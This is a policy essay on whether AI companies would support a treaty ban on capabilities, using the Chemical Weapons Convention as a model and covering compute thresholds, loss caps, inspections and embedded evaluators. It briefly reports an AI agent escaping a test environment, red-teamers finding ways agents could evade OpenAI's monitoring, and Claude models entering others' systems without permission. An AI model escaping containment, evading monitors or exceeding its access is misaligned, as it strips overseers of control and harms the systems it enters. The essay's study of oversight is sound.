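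Specialised firms have more at stake. Retrosynthesis software works backwards from a molecule to find ingredients and steps for making it, and a company that sells only this software would have nothing left to sell if it had to remove that ability. Drug companies pay for the software, but it could also suggest a way to make a nerve agent from ingredients that the CWC does not list. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), a record of its working group on AI, the tools include commercial and open-source products, and anyone can use some of them without registering.

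Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would also struggle to comply. A company that keeps its weights private can add a safeguard later or close a customer's account. Once a developer publishes its weights, users can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A strict ban on having the ability could therefore help companies with closed models compete against cheaper open ones, which gives the closed-model companies a commercial reason to support it.

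Cryptography has provided a partial test of how AI companies respond to requested limits on a narrow ability. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had found weaknesses and told the government about them. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

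So the companies kept the capability but limited who could use it. That suits their commercial interests, but there was also a public case for continuing the research, since defenders need to know about a weakness before they can repair it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that same week against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

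A ban on a general ability would threaten far more of AI companies' business. One candidate for such a ban is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do the research that produces better models, which then speed up the research. Companies want this ability because it makes all their other products improve faster. A ban on superintelligence would limit how good their main product could become. Companies have so far responded by proposing slower progress or limits that loosen over time, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed giving up these abilities permanently.

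| Ban | What AI companies would lose | Likely response | What is hardest to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | Almost nothing | Public support | Secret military command systems |
| Help with making weapons | Some sales to researchers, and far more for makers of chemistry software and open-weight models | Support for the aim, with disputes over tests and liability | Whether users can get round the safeguards |
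| Self-improving AI or superintelligence | Much of their expected growth | Support for a slower pace, opposition to a permanent ban | What companies do with models they have not released |

### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

The industry has funded both sides of the argument about regulation. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political action committees with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November elections and the pro-safety groups did well. It also found that AI decided few races, so the results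 are weak evidence of what the money achieved.

Federal policy has mostly left companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for companies to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, including chemical and biological ones. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check these controls, and a board committee should oversee the work. The accord created no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

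Two weeks later Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard resembles PhRMA's demand for probable cause before any inspection of a biological plant. Both would require strong evidence of danger before officials could act, although a regulator could gather that evidence more easily if companies also had to let evaluators in.

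The bill would also have overridden some state laws. On 7 December Amodei conceded that this part was too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the document as a nearly complete bill, according to 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report that includes his post. He said that federal rules should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to do more. He also defended the company's earlier approach to California's AI bills, which safety advocates and opponents of regulation had both criticised. He described it as an attempt to get the strictest rules that were politically possible.

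Amodei had set out the company's new position a week before. The law he wants would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators working inside companies. It would also make companies wait before using a new model to improve the next one, and slow development when safety work falls behind. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that people outside Anthropic responded coolly to these ideas.

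On the same day, 30 November, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check it or suggest a penalty. OpenAI had called for shared standards among leading developers a year earlier, according to Business Today (2025).

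Brockman has put his name to both this proposal and the campaign for light regulation. These positions conflict less than they appear to if he prefers limits that companies agree among themselves to limits that legislators impose.

### Statements and binding commitments

| Step | What it requires | What happens if a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Four layers of controls and audits | No legal penalty |
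| OpenAI's proposed limits | Nothing until companies agree on a first limit | No penalty proposed |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days before a new frontier model helps to improve the next | The company can change its own rule |
| Amodei's five principles | Nothing until legislators turn them into law | Depends on the law |
| California's SB 53 | The largest developers must publish how they manage serious risks | The state can seek fines |

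Changes to Anthropic's safety policy show why the last column matters. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it could not show adequate safeguards before a model reached a dangerous level of ability. Sofi writes that Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026 and replaced it with public goals that it calls non-binding. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cited the competitive pressure that the commitment was supposed to withstand, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

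Some voluntary steps have still slowed the companies down. OpenAI says that after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). These delays are better evidence of intent than an essay, because a company that cared only about its lead would have kept training. But each company chose how long to delay. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

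### Competitors outside the agreement

A company's willingness to wait depends partly on how far behind its competitors are. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, an American company legally required to wait 90 days could lose nearly all of that lead. With a 14-day wait, it would lose about a sixth.

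This is close to the worst case for the American company. Amodei's wait would apply to using a new model for AI research, and the company could meanwhile continue other work. The leading companies also have stronger models they have not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three at Anthropic, the latest of which, from November, clearly outperforms the best Claude model on sale. Even so, executives can use the Chinese competition to argue against almost any limit, and outsiders will struggle to tell when they are exaggerating.

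The CWC dealt with non-members partly by cutting off their supply of listed chemicals. An AI treaty could do the same with advanced chips, which the United States already restricts from export to China. Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking an agreement with China on AI safety. The controls protect Anthropic's lead whether or not an agreement follows, so the company's support for them does not show how it would treat a ban. Its reaction to a treaty that eased the controls in return for inspections in China would be better evidence.

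### What companies could declare

The CWC begins with things companies can count, such as tonnes of a chemical. The nearest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips in large data centres, which use enough electricity for outsiders to notice. A state could declare its data centres above a certain size, much as it declares plants that make ordinary organic chemicals. The declaration would show where someone could train a powerful model, but not whether anyone had done so.

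A training run is harder to count. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ of them. If each chip sustained 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of that size would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 58 days for a company with 50,000 chips. An inspector who knew how many chips a data centre had, and how busy they were, could estimate the largest run it might have completed.

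But the threshold can miss important models. 机器之心 reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, many far fewer. They included models that advanced the state of the art. California also counts later rounds of training, so some of these models may still pass its threshold. A treaty that counted only single runs would have exempted most of that year's Claude models. The CWC has the same problem with small, adaptable plants, but with AI, better methods also keep reducing the computing a dangerous model needs. Negotiators would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, and each reduction would cover more ordinary companies.

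OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers to measure the model itself. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8, or a loss of about 2.08, is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower score usually means a more capable model, so companies could agree not to go below a certain score until their safeguards improved.

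In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which companies teach it to write code and solve scientific problems by having it practise tasks and rewarding good results. Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game the measure, and that a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

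In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. He compared open-weight models that had the same perplexity but were released at different times. Their scores on a combined index of ability rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure of, even a perfectly enforced cap would only halve the speed of progress. It might achieve less, since companies would move money and researchers into methods the cap did not cover.

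Kaplan's technical objection is therefore sound, although his company would also gain from a measure that suited its own methods. A workable rule would probably need several measures, just as the CWC combines lists of chemicals with weight thresholds and a definition based on purpose.

The exchange also shows that some trade secrets are negotiable. AI companies rarely publish loss figures, because the figures show competitors how well a company trains its models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes Pachocki as admitting that publishing gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it, and Anthropic released its own figures within two weeks. Chemical companies disclose less under the CWC, which lets many plants report their output as a range.

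### Protecting the weights

Stealing a model's weights is more like stealing a drug company's engineered microbe than stealing a chemical recipe. Someone who steals a recipe still has to build a plant, but someone who steals the weights has the finished product and can copy it at almost no cost. A leak would also defeat the purpose of a ban by giving the thief the prohibited capability. AI companies therefore have a strong argument for never letting inspectors take the weights off-site.

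Inspectors would rarely need to take a copy of a model's weights. They could test the model on the company's own computers and leave with only the results, just as CWC inspectors can analyse a sample on site. But to judge what the model can do, they might have to test it without its safeguards. To learn whether the company had trained a more powerful model in secret, they would need records of how it had used its chips. Those records would reveal its research plans, which may be worth nearly as much to a competitor as the weights.

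### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest thing to a trial of such inspections began in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow cuts. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

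In an earlier exercise, two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors all runs for its most capable models. The researchers needed deep access to find these problems, and OpenAI let them publish what they found.

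These evaluators have some advantages over OPCW inspectors. They can stay for months, whereas inspections of most declared chemical plants last 24 hours. They can also publish what they find, while the OPCW keeps its inspection reports confidential.

These evaluators have much less power than OPCW inspectors, however. The OPCW chooses which plants to visit, and a government that refuses a visit breaks a treaty. AI companies choose their own evaluators and decide how much access to give them. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to the comparison with banking, arguing that bank examiners matter only when the state can impose serious penalties. METR can embarrass a company but cannot fine it. The trials also involved companies that wanted outsiders to find faults in their safety systems. The results show that a willing company can admit outsiders without obviously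 losing secrets, but not that inspectors would catch a company hiding a forbidden model. Britain's trials of CWC inspections at its own bases had the same limitation.

### An inspectorate modelled on the OPCW

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties for lessons about a future AI treaty. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international organisation 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for treaties between two countries. These organisations also relied much more on remote monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new body, with the OPCW's structure and its way of involving industry, that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

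They would also let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to accuse another. This responds to a weakness in the CWC, whose members have never requested a challenge inspection. But much of the monitoring data would come from companies, and a legitimate product launch might look like a forbidden training run. If the triggers were too sensitive, companies could fairly complain about false alarms. A host government could also still refuse entry, so automatic triggers might only delay the diplomatic dispute.

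Andersson Sundén and colleagues see three differences between AI and chemicals. One is that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This compares a finished weapon with general equipment. A chemical reactor is also dual use, and CWC inspectors already have to judge what a plant is for. AI differs in that the finished product can be dual use too.

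The point about staff is stronger. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The companies under inspection could therefore hire away the best inspectors, who would know a great deal about those companies' competitors. AI also changes within 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would need new procedures far more often than OPCW inspectors do. The CWC's members took more than twenty years to change its lists of chemicals for the first time.

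### The OPCW's own work on AI

The OPCW has studied AI as both a threat to the CWC and a tool for enforcing it. Its working group noted in September 2025 that retrosynthesis software might find routes to a chemical weapon that avoid the usual listed ingredients, which could let a cheat escape declarations that depend on them. The same software could help the OPCW predict such routes, and other AI tools could spot anomalies in monitoring data or help analyse samples. The group was less worried about automated laboratories, because making toxic chemicals still takes considerable human skill.

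The group's draft recommendations rely heavily on cooperation. One is to teach developers of chemistry software about the convention and encourage them to regulate themselves. In the longer term, the OPCW might work with companies that make generative AI to watch for misuse, such as attempts to design listed chemicals. Sofi writes that a report the OPCW released in March 2026 warned that AI could make harmful chemicals easier to design.

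Sofi complains that the OPCW has no authority over AI companies and cannot make one in San Francisco hand over its test results or give notice before releasing a model. He says developers publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but usually say less about chemical attacks. He wants the law to make every developer submit its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to an outside body of experts.

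The complaint is accurate, but it overstates how different the chemical industry's position is. Chemical companies don't answer directly to the OPCW either; they answer to their National Authority. The more important difference is that the CWC's declarations cover chemicals and plants, and governments have not created similar duties for software. Even without a new treaty, a government could require AI developers to report tests of whether their models can help make chemical weapons to its National Authority. The authority would need staff who could understand the results, and companies would want confidentiality for tests that might serve as instructions.

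### Why AI companies might help with a ban

A rule that applied to every AI company would let a cautious one slow down without losing customers to a reckless one. OpenAI gives this as its reason for wanting shared limits, and Kaplan's explanation for dropping Anthropic's pause commitment also supports them. Other industries have acted on similar motives. Chemical associations asked in 1991 for inspections to cover more of their competitors, and DNA makers that screen their orders now want a law requiring all DNA makers to do so.

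A ban on AI more capable than today's would leave existing products on sale. The leading companies could keep their customers while the law stopped challengers from overtaking them, and they might save money on training. They may therefore prefer such a ban to one on something they already sell.

Companies also have reason to fear each other's accidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. A serious disaster could bring harsh laws for the whole industry, including careful companies, as the chemical industry learned after Bhopal.

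Investors may tolerate some restraint. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its 14-day waiting period, according to Parekh, who cites Reuters. One morning's trading proves little, though, especially about such a short wait.

### Why they might block one or weaken it

A permanent ban on more capable AI would remove the growth that investors have paid for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. Karpf replies that a company's moral concerns and its self-interest cannot be reconciled, and that Anthropic was not worried enough to delay its share sale. OpenAI said it would delay its own sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". According to Basu, it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

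Companies may be less likely to oppose a ban openly than to support a rule that changes little. They know more than governments about how to measure AI, so officials will ask for their advice, as diplomats asked the chemical industry. A company could recommend a metric that leaves out its most productive methods, a threshold just above its current models, or a standard of proof that regulators can never meet. Each might have a respectable technical justification. PhRMA's arguments about trade secrets were often reasonable too, but they helped produce inspections that officials thought too weak to be worth having.

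Customers would add to the pressure, because millions of people and businesses use general models and many would object if a ban made their software worse or more expensive. Buyers of synthetic DNA fought parts of California's screening law, while several sellers supported a federal one. By contrast, sellers and buyers could both oppose a ban on a general AI ability.

AI companies may not have to lead the opposition to a ban. The US government wanted the CWC's inspections, but in 2026 the Trump administration wanted faster AI development and self-regulation. OpenAI recognises in its proposal that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A government that wants an AI capability for its own security will more readily accept a company's objections to banning it.

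The chemical precedent therefore applies best to a ban on AI control of nuclear launch, and fairly well to a ban on AI help with weapons. It is a poor guide to a permanent ban on self-improving AI or superintelligence, which would require companies to give up the future they expect. Companies could most plausibly help restrict these abilities by supporting a temporary limit that binds all their main competitors.

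Companies could show that their support for regulation is sincere by backing a bill that sets a specific limit, gives an outside body the power to check compliance, and includes a penalty they cannot waive. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects AI legislation to have a better chance once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist it. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will follow through on its stated support, and that this will soon be clear.
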